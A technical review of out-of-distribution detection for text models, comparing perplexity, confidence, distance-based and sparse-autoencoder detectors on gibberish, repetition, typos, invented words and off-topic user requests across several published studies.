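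### Small edits and repetition

Both detectors did badly on most of the "challenge" datasets, which their makers had designed to expose weaknesses in classifiers. The AUROCs were as follows:

| OOD inputs | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews minimally edited to reverse the verdict | 0.535 | 0.637 |
| Sentence pairs built from templates, with many shared words | 0.983 | 0.550 |
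| "and false is not true" added | 0.445 | 0.605 |
| "and true is true" added once | 0.424 | 0.617 |
| "and true is true" added five times | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| One word misspelt | 0.439 | 0.577 |
| Second sentence repeats the first with an opposite word | 0.045 | 0.553 |
| Numerical reasoning | 0.275 | 0.758 |

Perplexity fails badly on repetition because repeated text is easy for a language model to predict. By the fifth "and true is true", almost every word is predictable, so the whole text gets a lower perplexity than normal text and looks more normal to the detector. An attacker could exploit this by padding a request with a repeated phrase.

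Confidence fails because sentence-pair classifiers often treat many shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. The challenge sets include pairs that share many words but where neither sentence follows from the other, so the classifier labels them wrongly with high confidence.

An operator who knew only the kind of shift could not have predicted whether perplexity would work on these datasets. The templated pairs and the added phrases both count as background shift, yet perplexity scored 0.983 on the first and below 0.5 on the second.

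### The same model before and after fine-tuning

Arora and colleagues left out distance-based detectors. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, added them, and measured each distance twice, once in RoBERTa as downloaded and once after fine-tuning it as a classifier on the ID data. They used four tests for each kind of shift. The background tests paired two sets of film reviews with each other, and tweets with Wikipedia comments. The semantic tests held out classes of news or of requests to a digital assistant. The average AUROCs were:

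| Detector | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (GPT-2) | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis distance, pretrained | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance, fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbours, pretrained | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Fine-tuning the model affected detection here much more than the choice between Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, which made little difference. It greatly improved detection of one kind of shift and greatly worsened detection of the other.

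Angles between vectors help explain the gain on semantic shift. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, measured them for 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts on 20 topics. In the pretrained model, the average vectors of different topics were only 1.5 degrees apart, while a typical post was 4.3 degrees from its own topic's average, so the topics overlapped almost completely. After one pass of fine-tuning, the averages were 91 degrees apart and a typical post was 20 degrees from its own topic's average. This separation leaves room between the topics for texts on a new one.

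The loss on background shift has to do with the training, which doesn't reward a model for preserving differences in surface form. Suppose the cookery company fine-tunes a classifier to sort questions into baking, meat and vegetables. The training rewards it for grouping all baking questions together, however they are typed. A garbled baking question therefore ends up among the tidy ones in the model's representation space, and no distance measured in that space can reveal the garbling.

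Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning RoBERTa on film reviews and repeatedly checking whether a simple classifier could recover two facts from its vectors: the length of a sentence, and whether someone had swapped two of its words. Both became harder to recover as training went on, and detection of longer reviews declined too. This was only a correlation, so they also tried training methods meant to preserve the pretrained features. They measured the miss rate, the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95 percent of normal ones. The most effective method trained the final classification layer first and then the rest of the model. It lowered the miss rate on background shift from 81 to 60 percent, as the explanation predicts, but the model without fine-tuning missed only 30 percent. It also raised the miss rate on semantic shift from 34 to 42 percent.

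Work on images points to a similar mechanism. *Activation Subspaces for Out of Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) splits an image classifier's activations into the part that most affects its decision and the part that affects it least. The least influential part detected large shifts better than the full activations did, because training had left it mostly unchanged.

A fine-tuned classifier isn't guaranteed to detect new classes either. The paper *Position* argues that a classifier trained only on known classes cannot be expected to recognise unknown ones, since nothing stops a classifier of cats and dogs from confidently mislabelling an aeroplane. The averages of 0.89 show that fine-tuned distances often do work for new classes, but training didn't optimise the model to detect them.

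### Averaging the two distances

Chen and colleagues then combined the pretrained and fine-tuned models in a score called GNOME. Distances in the two models are on different scales, so GNOME first expresses each in standard deviations from its average on normal texts:

S(x) = ½ [ (D_pre(x) − μ_pre) / σ_pre + (D_ft(x) − μ_ft) / σ_ft ]

Here D_pre and D_ft are the Mahalanobis distances in the pretrained and fine-tuned models, and μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of those distances on held-out ID texts. If a garbled recipe question is three standard deviations above the mean in the pretrained model and at the mean in the fine-tuned one, it scores 1.5. A well-formed tax question with the opposite pattern also scores 1.5. The average detects both but doesn't show which kind of shift occurred, so an operator who needs to know that would have to keep the two distances separate.

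GNOME had a miss rate of 37 percent on background shift and 36 percent on semantic shift. The better single distance for each kind of shift had a lower miss rate, 30 and 34 percent respectively, but these two distances came from different models, and using only one of them would have meant a miss rate of 71 or 81 percent on the other kind of shift. Averaging the distances from two fine-tuned models still gave an overall miss rate of 56 percent, so GNOME's gain came from combining different information, not from running two models.

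The averages hide large differences between tests. GNOME missed 0.04 percent with short film-review excerpts as ID and full reviews as OOD, but 86 percent with Wikipedia comments as ID and tweets as OOD. The film-review test is easy for a detector that responds to length, because the excerpts average 19 tokens and the full reviews 230, as Chen and colleagues point out. The toxicity test has no such obvious difference, and even the pretrained distance missed 44 percent in one direction and 74 percent in the other.

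Pooling also affects how well the detector handles semantic shift relative to background shift. Chen and colleagues had used the vector of a single special token that RoBERTa adds to each text. When they averaged all token vectors from the first and last layers instead, the pretrained distance's miss rate fell from 71 to 48 percent on semantic shift and rose from 30 to 36 percent on background shift. The pretrained model therefore contained some information about topic that was not available from the single vector.

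### Is a new "domain" mostly a new form?

Uppaal and colleagues were more optimistic about pretrained models in the same year, calling them "near perfect" at detecting texts from another domain without any fine-tuning. They used 20 Newsgroups posts as the reference set and seven other datasets as OOD. Mahalanobis distance in pretrained RoBERTa got an AUROC of 1.000 on six datasets and 0.990 on the seventh. Fine-tuned versions did worse, scoring between 0.92 and 0.98.

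Baran and colleagues use "domain" to mean a dataset, and their datasets differ greatly in form. The OOD texts included image captions, requests to a chatbot and single sentences from film reviews. News items from HuffPost were among the texts detected with perfect scores, even though they share subjects such as sport and technology with the newsgroups. The texts in their version of the HuffPost data average 10 words, whereas their newsgroup posts on computing, politics and sport average more than 200.

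Two other results in Uppaal and colleagues' study separate the effect of form from that of subject more cleanly. Pretrained Mahalanobis distance scored 0.996 at distinguishing full film reviews from single sentences from film reviews, which share a subject and a set of labels but differ in form. It scored 0.550, hardly better than chance, on HuffPost categories, which share a source and a form but differ in subject. The "domain" shift in the headline result therefore seems to be mostly a shift in form.

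Length can't be the only factor, however. The seventh dataset, with the score of 0.990, consisted of full film reviews, which average about 230 words and are about as long as many newsgroup posts. Vocabulary, layout and subject must also have helped.

The pretrained model's representations also carry some information about subject. On the HuffPost categories, the distance to the nearest neighbour scored 0.816, compared with 0.550 for Mahalanobis distance, and fine-tuning raised the nearest-neighbour score to 0.925. The HuffPost categories are close to one another, so a pretrained model might do better with subjects as far apart as cookery and tax.

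### Why the same test can give different scores

Baran and colleagues kept RoBERTa as the base model, fine-tuned it on each ID dataset and compared eight detectors. On semantic shift, where the model was fine-tuned on one broad newsgroup subject, such as computing, and the OOD posts came from another, such as politics, confidence-based detection averaged 0.93 and nearest-neighbour detection 0.97. On background shift between review collections, the averages were 0.82 and 0.92. GradNorm, which uses gradients in the classification layer, beat confidence on semantic shift with 0.95 but fell to 0.72 on background shift.

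The size of a semantic shift mattered as well. Nearest neighbours scored 0.95 or more on every pair of broad newsgroup subjects, but 0.801 on new categories of news headlines. With the same headlines as the reference, the detector scored 0.929 on tweets about similar topics. This suggests that it responded more to a change of style than to a change of topic, although the tweets were also about three times as long as the headlines.

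These nearest-neighbour results are hard to reconcile with the claim that fine-tuning ruins the detection of background shift. With full film reviews as ID and single sentences as OOD, Baran and colleagues' fine-tuned nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.978, while Uppaal and colleagues' scored 0.865. Longer training may explain part of the gap. Uppaal and colleagues' score fell from 0.894 after one pass through the training data to 0.865 after ten, whereas Baran and colleagues stopped training when the classifier no longer improved. But even the score after one pass was well below 0.978, so other choices must have mattered too.

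BLOOD, which measures how sharply the layers transform a text, looked like a candidate for detecting background shift. Jelenić and colleagues tested it on RoBERTa and a similar model, ELECTRA. For semantic shift, they treated half the newsgroup topics as ID and the other half as OOD. For background shift, they used short film-review excerpts as ID and business reviews as OOD.

| Model and shift | BLOOD | Confidence | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned |
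|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, semantic | 0.616 | 0.695 | 0.720 |
| RoBERTa, background | 0.627 | 0.543 | 0.594 |
| ELECTRA, semantic | 0.625 | 0.632 | 0.642 |
| ELECTRA, background | 0.594 | 0.430 | 0.393 |

BLOOD had the highest score on background shift in both models, and Jelenić and colleagues conclude that it detects background shift more effectively than semantic shift. But its scores on the two shifts barely differ, and on ELECTRA its background score is lower. BLOOD came first on background shift mainly because the other detectors' scores fell so far. Jelenić and colleagues suspect that the classifiers were more confident on the business reviews than on ID texts because the reviews were longer and so contained more clues. They think BLOOD avoids this problem because it measures how a model encodes a text, whereas most of the other detectors use the model's output.

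Three of the studies used the same test of excerpts against business reviews, so their scores can be compared. RoBERTa's confidence scored 0.543, 0.575 and 0.757. This variation of about 0.2, for the same detector on the same two datasets, is roughly as large as many of the differences between detectors. GPT-2's perplexity reached 0.987 on this test, far above BLOOD's 0.627, but unlike BLOOD it requires access to ID texts.

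### What later work has confirmed and changed

Later benchmarks have confirmed that no detector is best on every dataset. *NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 methods on eight datasets, training each method only on normal texts. DATE, which trains a small network to spot replaced words and scores a text token by token, was best on spam text messages, with an AUROC of 0.940. LUNAR, a neighbour-based detector, won most often overall when applied to vectors from OpenAI's large embedding model, but this combination scored 0.719 on spam. On news topics, it scored 0.923 and DATE scored 0.812. Spam is full of phone numbers, odd formatting and words like "urgent", which a token-level method can pick up directly, while an unfamiliar news topic has fewer such markers.

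The division between form and meaning seems to recur here, but it depended on the large embedding model. With vectors from BERT, which is about the size of RoBERTa, the same LUNAR detector scored 0.769 on the news topics, below DATE. On longer news articles with food as the unfamiliar topic, the best detector using BERT vectors scored 0.670 and DATE scored 0.749. The benchmark gives little evidence that vectors from a small model are the better choice for detecting unfamiliar topics.

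Its labels may also be unreliable. World news is the anomalous class in the first news test, but both printed examples of anomalies are stock-market reports, which most readers would classify as business.

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, a 2026 study of images, found that detector rankings did not carry over from one kind of data to another. The detector NegLabel compares an image with a long list of words for things outside the known classes. Compared with a simpler method, it lowered the miss rate by 13.1 percentage points on photographs of everyday objects and raised it by 38.4 points on handwritten digits. NegLabel had selected almost the same words for both, and they were of little use for digits. The kind of shift mattered in this case because the detector relied on outside knowledge that covered only some shifts.

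For language models that generate text, *How Language Models Process Out-of-Distribution Inputs* proposes that embeddings capture what a text is about and so suit detecting changes of topic, while the path of the hidden states through the layers carries a separate signal. This may be compatible with the finding that pretrained vectors are good at detecting changes of form and poor at detecting changes of topic, despite the apparent conflict, because the earlier tests often let length and format vary freely, while the newer work controls for length. Under that control, several detectors that had seemed effective fell to near chance, which casts doubt on any older result where the in-distribution and out-of-distribution texts differed greatly in length.

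### Gibberish, off-topic questions and misleading answers together

None of these studies tested one internal-signal detector in a single small model on all three of gibberish, off-topic questions and misleading answers. Baran and colleagues came closest. Using the same RoBERTa classifier and reference set throughout, their nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.676 on headlines made of shuffled familiar words, 0.801 on new news categories and 0.996 on foreign languages. They did not test it on true or false answers.

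Research on detecting false answers has mostly developed separately from research on out-of-distribution detection. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) adapted two detectors designed for classifiers and applied them to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on questions that invite common misconceptions. The detectors were competitive with other methods that need only one answer per question. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested classifiers trained on models' internal activity to recognise false answers. The best method varied with the dataset, model and task, and performance was near random on data unlike the training data, even when the new questions had a similar structure.

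Scores from these separate lines of work can't be compared directly, because one detector's score varied by 0.2 between studies of the same two datasets. A direct comparison would need the same model, reference set and threshold throughout, with the three kinds of input matched in length.

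## How well do detectors catch gibberish and damaged text?

Detectors catch heavily damaged text well. Light damage and shuffled words are harder, and perplexity tends to rank endless repetition as more normal than ordinary prose. People may call all of these gibberish, but they differ from normal text in different ways, so perplexity and hidden-state distance should respond differently to each:

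| Kind of text | Example | Expected perplexity | Expected distance from the reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | xq7 vv%2 kkj] | High | Large |
| Random tokens | harbour == Tuesday ibn glyph | Very high | Large |
| Shuffled words | egg long an boil how I do | High | None in averaged starting vectors, some in later layers |
| Invented words in correct grammar | How long should I brone a flimp? | High on the invented words, low on the rest | Unclear, because the grammar is normal |
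| Endless repetition | boil an egg boil an egg boil an egg | Low | Little change in averaged starting vectors, unclear later |
| Typos | How logn shuold I boil an egg? | Higher the more words have typos | Larger the more words have typos |

### Random characters and random tokens

Random tokens are the easiest gibberish to detect with perplexity. If each token is drawn at random from V equally likely tokens, no model can do better on average than giving every token a probability of 1/V. The perplexity of a long random text is therefore at least about V, which is roughly 50,000 for GPT-2. For random letters, the minimum is only about 26 if all 26 letters are equally likely, because a model can start to predict more random letters after seeing a few. Real models should have higher perplexity than that, but random letters can still have lower perplexity than random tokens.

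Hidden-state distance should also be large for random tokens. Common words such as "the" and "how" strongly affect a normal text's average vector, whereas most random tokens are rare, so their average lies elsewhere. This is mainly an effect of word frequency, which early layers encode strongly. Baran and colleagues' test with foreign-language text is the closest comparison described so far to a test of random characters, and most detectors did very well on it.

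Meaningless input can still activate features that look meaningful. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) fed 1.3 million images of random noise to CLIP, a model that processes images, and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on its hidden states. When they ran real photographs through the model, many of the SAE features each responded consistently to one kind of object. If text models behave the same way, finding a recognisable concept among the features behind an alarm isn't evidence that the input had any content.

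### Shuffled words

Shuffling a text changes the order of its words but keeps the same words and length. Perplexity should rise because each word is harder to predict from the ones before it. It should rise less than for random tokens because the shuffled words still belong to one subject.

Suresh and colleagues cut texts into pieces of 1, 2, 6, 10 or 30 words, shuffled the pieces, and counted the active SAE features at each layer of the language model Pythia-160M. Shuffling raised the count, even though a shuffled text has less coherent content to represent. The increase was largest at layer 9, where texts shuffled word by word activated 81 more features on average than the originals. Larger pieces produced smaller increases. All the versions contained the same words, so the increase must have come from the broken order.

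These are averages over many texts, and Suresh and colleagues did not report how often a single shuffled text would stand out. Baran and colleagues' detectors did poorly on a similar test, the headlines filled with random words from the same news category, possibly because they used a model fine-tuned to sort news by category, a task that depends little on word order. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make swapped words harder to recover. Headlines are also short, so they have less word order to disturb.

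### Invented words in correct grammar

Researchers call sentences such as "How long should I brone a flimp?" Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) built a test set of them by keeping the syntax of ordinary sentences and replacing words with pseudowords, which look like English words but have no meaning. *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language* (Lupyan and Yang, 2026) used a similar method to turn "A boy walked into a store to buy some gum" into "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill".

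Perplexity should be high at "throse" and "ghoathe" and low at "into a", so the average depends on how many words the writer has replaced. The average should fall if the writer repeats the same invented words.

The remaining words, endings and numbers can be enough for a model to recover some of the original meaning. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly restored "88 receptions for 884 yards" from a nonsense version of an American football story that kept the numbers 88 and 884. Lupyan and Yang asked GPT-5.1 to translate 150 nonsense passages back into English. The translations had an average similarity of 0.59 to the originals, compared with 0.43 to random passages of the same genre.

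Small models are unlikely to do as well as these large ones. Lupyan and Yang report that base models couldn't do the task at all, that chat models without step-by-step reasoning did it badly, and that only reasoning models succeeded. The spelling of the invented words probably doesn't help much. People get hints about meaning from parts of words, such as the "gl" in "glitter" and "glow", but *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found that language models showed little sensitivity to them.

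It is hard to predict how well hidden-state distance would work. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the neurons models use for ordinary English and for Jabberwocky sentences overlap substantially. Part of a model's activity may therefore look normal when the grammar is normal, which could make the two kinds of text harder to separate. The study did not test a detector.

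Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* that some strings people can hardly read still carry meaning for a model, so text with high perplexity can still be meaningful to the model.

### Repetition is easy to predict

Repetition is the exception because a model can predict it easily, as Arora and colleagues showed with "and true is true". *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect in a 750-million-parameter model. The researchers took 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 made of random tokens. They repeated each sentence up to 100 times and recorded the probability of every token in every copy.

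After one earlier copy of the text, more than 90 percent of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. Their probability rose with further copies, then levelled off. This happened even with the random tokens, but probability rose faster and further for sentences that were more probable to begin with.

The effect on perplexity can be dramatic. Suppose a string of random tokens has a perplexity of 50,000 the first time it appears, and the tokens in later copies have a probability of 1/2 on average (taking the average over log-probabilities). For ten copies, the perplexity of the whole text is

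exp( (log 50,000 + 9 log 2) / 10 ) ≈ 5.5

This is lower than a small model would give most ordinary prose, so repetition has made one of the most anomalous inputs look like one of the most normal by this measure.

Xu and colleagues suggest that models learn a shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words earlier in the context. Copying is often useful because names and set phrases recur in real documents, but people almost never repeat whole sentences back to back. In Xu and colleagues' Wikipedia training text, only 0.02 percent of sentences repeated the one before. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) argues that the effect is a by-product of repetitive patterns in the training data. A GPT-2 model trained with a method called repetition dropout no longer fell into endless loops.

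The problem also matters for checking a model's own output, because models can get stuck in such loops while generating text. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which covers small models that read text from images, describes the same feedback, in which each repetition makes the next one more probable. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) notes that looping text had surprisingly low perplexity and recommends adding other measures.

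Reversing the score would not help, since it would make random strings look normal. A two-sided threshold, which flags unusually low or high perplexity, could catch both random strings and repeated phrases, but it would also flag stock phrases and famous quotations. Counting repeated phrases is simpler and doesn't need a model.

Averaging hidden states doesn't solve the problem either. If the starting vectors hold no information about position, ten copies of a sentence have the same average as one copy. The averages could differ in later layers, because attention lets each copy draw on the earlier ones, but none of these studies tested whether a distance detector detects this difference.

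### Typos in a model trained without them

Typos are a milder kind of damage, and an experimenter can add them gradually. *At the Edge of Understanding* did this with an eight-layer, 25-million-parameter variant of GPT-2, trained from scratch on the typo-free TinyStories dataset. With ordinary tokens, a misspelling can split a word into different pieces and change the length of the input. The model avoids this problem by processing text one character at a time.

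The experiment had four steps:

1. Train an SAE on the model's hidden states at each layer, using the same clean stories.
2. Choose a share of the words in a story, from none to all of them.
3. Put one typo in each chosen word by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key, or changing the capitalisation. None of these changes the number of characters.
4. Count how many different SAE features become active over the whole text.

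The number of active features rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words. At layer 6, stories with a typo in every word activated nearly 30 percent more features than clean ones. This result is an average over 50 stories, each with 50 random arrangements of typos, and it varied little between arrangements. The paper calls the extra features spurious because nothing in the original story accounts for them.

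A feature count alone ignores how rare the features are and how well they reconstruct the hidden state. The paper therefore combines these in an "energy score", which is unrelated to the classifier energy of Liu and colleagues:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log( (1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ )

Here x is the hidden state and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The first term is the reconstruction error divided by s, the median error on the training data. In the second term, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples in which it is active. A feature active in 1 percent of examples has a weight of log 99, or 4.6, while one active in half has a weight of zero. The score is high when the SAE reconstructs a hidden state badly or when rare features are strongly active.

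To compare this score with two older measures, the paper trained a linear classifier on each measure separately. Entropy usually means how uncertain a model's predictions are. The AUROCs were:

| Measure | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| SAE energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Both measures based on hidden states detected heavy damage almost perfectly and light damage fairly well. Entropy's weak result doesn't necessarily apply to perplexity, because a model can confidently predict the wrong next letter, which gives low entropy but high perplexity.

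The labels helped the classifiers only a little, because a linear classifier with one number as input can choose which direction counts as anomalous but can't otherwise reorder the texts. A threshold set from clean stories alone also worked well for heavy damage. Flagging every text whose energy was more than two standard deviations above the clean stories' mean caught 99.8 percent of stories with typos in 80 percent of their words, and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of clean ones.

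The "light" damage put typos in 20 percent of the words, which is heavy by everyday standards. The model can process 1,024 characters at once, or roughly 200 short words, so a full-length input could contain about 40 typos. A cookery question with a single typo gives a detector far less evidence of damage. Perplexity did worse than chance on Arora and colleagues' test with one misspelt word.

When 80 percent of words had typos, detectors at different layers flagged mostly the same stories. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect, so even the first layer was enough to detect this kind of damage.

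The energy score also rose for text without added typos. Its mean was 528 for clean stories, 558 for modern poetry, 569 for stories with typos in half the words, and 600 for Shakespeare. It is reasonable for a model trained only on simple stories to score Shakespeare as more anomalous than misspelt stories, but this means an operator can't tell from the score whether a text is damaged or just written in an unfamiliar style.

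### What carries over to Llama 3.1 8B

The paper repeated parts of the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, which is well above the 4-billion-parameter limit for a small model. With an existing SAE for layer 19, the mean energy was 772 for clean stories and 859 for the same stories with typos in 80 percent of the words. Typos also raised the energy in the small model, but the scores of clean and damaged stories overlapped more in Llama. The paper's explanation is that Llama's huge training set probably contained many typos, so they are less unusual for it.

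The number of active features also rose with typos in exam questions, by up to 10 percent on one benchmark when 75 percent of the words had typos. This isn't directly comparable with the 30 percent in the small model, because the texts and the SAE were different. Llama's tokens can also be whole words, and a misspelt word often splits into several tokens. Some of the extra features may have become active just because the input had more tokens, an explanation the character-level experiment had ruled out.

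Typos also made the answers worse, so a detector that flags them isn't always raising a false alarm. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent when 5 percent of the words had typos. But the size of the effect is uncertain. On a version of the test designed to exclude questions the model might have memorised, accuracy fell only from 53.7 to 46.3 percent, even with typos in 75 percent of the words.

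### Finding grammatical errors

Grammatical errors are subtler still, since the words may all be spelt correctly and mostly in the right order. In *Oddballness*, Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2024) tried to find such errors using a language model's token probabilities, without training the model for the task.

The obvious method, flagging every improbable token, would also flag some normal text, because sometimes every possible next token is improbable. After "my favourite ingredient is", a model might give 100 ingredients a probability of 0.01 each, and none of them would be strange. After "preheat the", it might give "oven" a probability of 0.99 and "over" the same 0.01 as each ingredient, but "over" is probably a mistake.

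Oddballness compares a token's probability, pᵢ, with those of all the alternatives:

ξ(pᵢ) = Σⱼ max(0, pⱼ − pᵢ)

It adds up the differences in probability between the actual token and each more probable alternative. For "over" the result is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, while for any of the 100 ingredients it is zero. The most probable token always scores zero, even if its probability is low.

Graliński and colleagues tested oddballness on essays by intermediate learners of English, using labelled essays to choose a threshold for each method. They measured success with F0.5, which combines the share of flagged words that are errors with the share of errors found, and gives more weight to the first. GPT-2 small scored 39.2 out of 100 with oddballness and 37.7 with plain probability.

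The improvement is small, and both scores are far below the 72.9 that an earlier system reached after training on labelled errors. A larger model didn't help. Mistral 7B, with more than fifty times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, scored 38.0 with oddballness. Graliński and colleagues suggest that models flag clumsy but correct wording, which is common in learners' essays. An unusual word choice and a grammatical error can be equally improbable, so token probabilities alone don't separate them.

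### What success on gibberish proves

If a detector scores random strings higher than recipe questions, its score tracks some difference between them in the intended direction. The test doesn't show which difference, because random strings differ from normal text in token frequency, length and spelling. A short script that counts words missing from a dictionary would also get an AUROC close to 1.

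More informative tests remove these differences one at a time. Drawing random tokens at their reference-set frequencies removes the difference in frequency. Comparing texts with the same number of tokens removes the difference in length, which Saghir found can inflate a detector's score by itself. Shuffling whole words changes their order but keeps the frequency, spelling and approximate length the same, so a detector that catches random strings but not shuffled sentences is probably responding to individual tokens rather than to how they fit together. None of these tests changes the subject, so a detector could pass them all and still give a plain tax question the same score as a plain recipe question.

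## Can they recognise a well-formed question on the wrong topic?

Detectors separate broad subjects well, but they are much less reliable when an off-topic question is close to the supported topic, such as a question about a bank balance sent to a service that only makes transfers. In most tests, the off-topic questions also use different words from the normal ones, so a high score doesn't show whether the detector responded to a question's meaning or only to its vocabulary.

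### A test built from user requests

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, the most widely used test of this kind. It contains 22,500 requests to a digital assistant, sorted into 150 intents, or things a user might want, across ten domains including banking, travel, and kitchen and dining. One request about food expiry reads "is rice ok after 3 days in the refrigerator". Another 1,200 requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing", match none of the intents and are called out-of-scope.

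Paid crowd workers wrote both the in-scope and the out-of-scope requests. Some of the out-of-scope requests were failed attempts to write for a particular intent. Others were written in response to prompts on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia, with at most four requests per prompt. Larson and colleagues put everything in lower case and removed the final punctuation. Form therefore gives a detector little help in telling the two kinds apart, unlike in tests that compare newsgroup posts with film reviews.

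A classifier that used only word counts picked the right intent for 88 percent of the dataset's in-scope requests, against 96 percent for BERT. When each classifier rejected requests on which it had low confidence, the word-count classifier caught 18 percent of the out-of-scope requests and BERT caught 52 percent. Each classifier had its own threshold, so these figures don't measure exactly how much information the words contain. But adding 250 labelled out-of-scope examples to the word-count classifier's training data raised its figure only to 30 percent, so the out-of-scope requests seem to share few words that distinguish them from in-scope ones.

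### Another domain, or another request at the same bank

Far-OOD inputs come from a different domain than the reference set, and near-OOD inputs come from the same domain but a different class. In a banking example from *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023), the reference set contains requests like "I would like to make a transfer", and "What is in my bank accounts?" is near-OOD.

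CLINC150's out-of-scope requests don't clearly belong to either group. Several studies call them near-OOD because they look like the in-scope requests. But for an assistant that handles only banking, nearly all of them are about something else. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) checked 100 of them in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* and found four related to banking and none to credit cards.

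Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues built a harder test by withholding five of the 15 banking intents, including transfers and account balance, and chose ones that resembled the remaining ten. They then trained RoBERTa on ten examples of each remaining intent and used its confidence to detect requests outside those intents. This method caught 96 percent of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests and classified 89 percent of the normal ones correctly. In the test with the withheld banking intents, the figures fell to 86 and 77 percent, even though the researchers had tuned the threshold separately for each test.

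Liu, Zhan and colleagues found a similar gap in LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, all above the limit for small models. They measured Mahalanobis distance from the last token's hidden state, without fine-tuning. The AUROCs were:

| Reference set | Kind of test | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | Far | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Newsgroup posts | Far | 0.997 | 1.000 |
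| Half of the banking intents | Near | 0.896 | 0.951 |
| Half of the travel intents | Near | 0.895 | 0.959 |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.896 can still miss many out-of-distribution requests. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of normal banking requests, the 7B model also accepted 57 percent of the out-of-distribution ones.

The far-OOD scores are weak evidence that a detector recognises topic, because the texts also differed in form. One example pairs a statement from a film review, "Nelson's intentions are good", with the question "Who was the first American in space?" A detector could tell them apart by grammar or punctuation. The near-OOD requests share a style, so those scores are better evidence that a detector responds to the content of a request.

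Fine-tuning the 7B model to name the intent raised its banking score to 0.958, compared with 0.821 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. When questions about a bank balance counted as normal, RoBERTa tended to accept questions about bills too, such as "what are my bills this month". LLaMA usually rejected these, but it accepted "what is the balance on my bills". That question shares the word "balance" with the reference set, so a detector that relies on vocabulary would probably accept it, though a careless human reader might too.

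Storing the 7B model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32, a common way to save memory, lowered its score on the film-review test from 0.991 to 0.955. The study dates from 2023 and its models are long out of date, but this drop still matters for anyone planning to run a detector on a phone.

### What the likelihood ratio picks up

Zhang and colleagues tested their likelihood ratio between a base model and its fine-tuned version, mainly on Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. With newsgroup posts as the reference set, the ratio scored at least 0.995 on the far-OOD tests against film reviews and sentence pairs. The fine-tuned model's probability alone scored only 0.008 against single sentences from film reviews, meaning it ranked the texts almost exactly backwards. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to length, since a short text has fewer tokens to lower its probability.

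Length may also have improved the ratio's results. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-probability of every token by 0.1 in any text. The log of the ratio is then −30 for a 300-token post and −2 for a 20-token sentence, so the short text looks more anomalous even though fine-tuning affected every token equally. But the ratio also scored about 1.000 on full film reviews, which are roughly as long as newsgroup posts, so length can't be the whole explanation. The subjects and vocabulary also differed.

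Zhang and colleagues then tried three sets of user requests. On SNIPS, where the normal requests concern music, books and films and the others concern weather and restaurants, Llama 2 7B scored 0.993. Each subject has its own vocabulary, so a list of familiar words might also do well. On ROSTD, another set of requests to an assistant, the model scored 0.994. On CLINC150, which has a broad scope and less distinctive out-of-scope requests, it scored 0.917. An older method that uses intent labels to measure Mahalanobis distance scored 0.982 on CLINC150. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 150 labelled intents gave that method a lot of extra information.

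Without any spam in training, the ratio scored 0.866 at detecting spam text messages, while the fine-tuned model's probability alone scored 0.960. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to evade filters, and misspellings largely cancel out in the ratio. On the Enron emails, the ratio did much better than the probability alone, scoring 0.991 against 0.721. However, a naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that usually works from word counts, reached 0.992 on those emails after training on labelled spam, so vocabulary could explain the ratio's success there.

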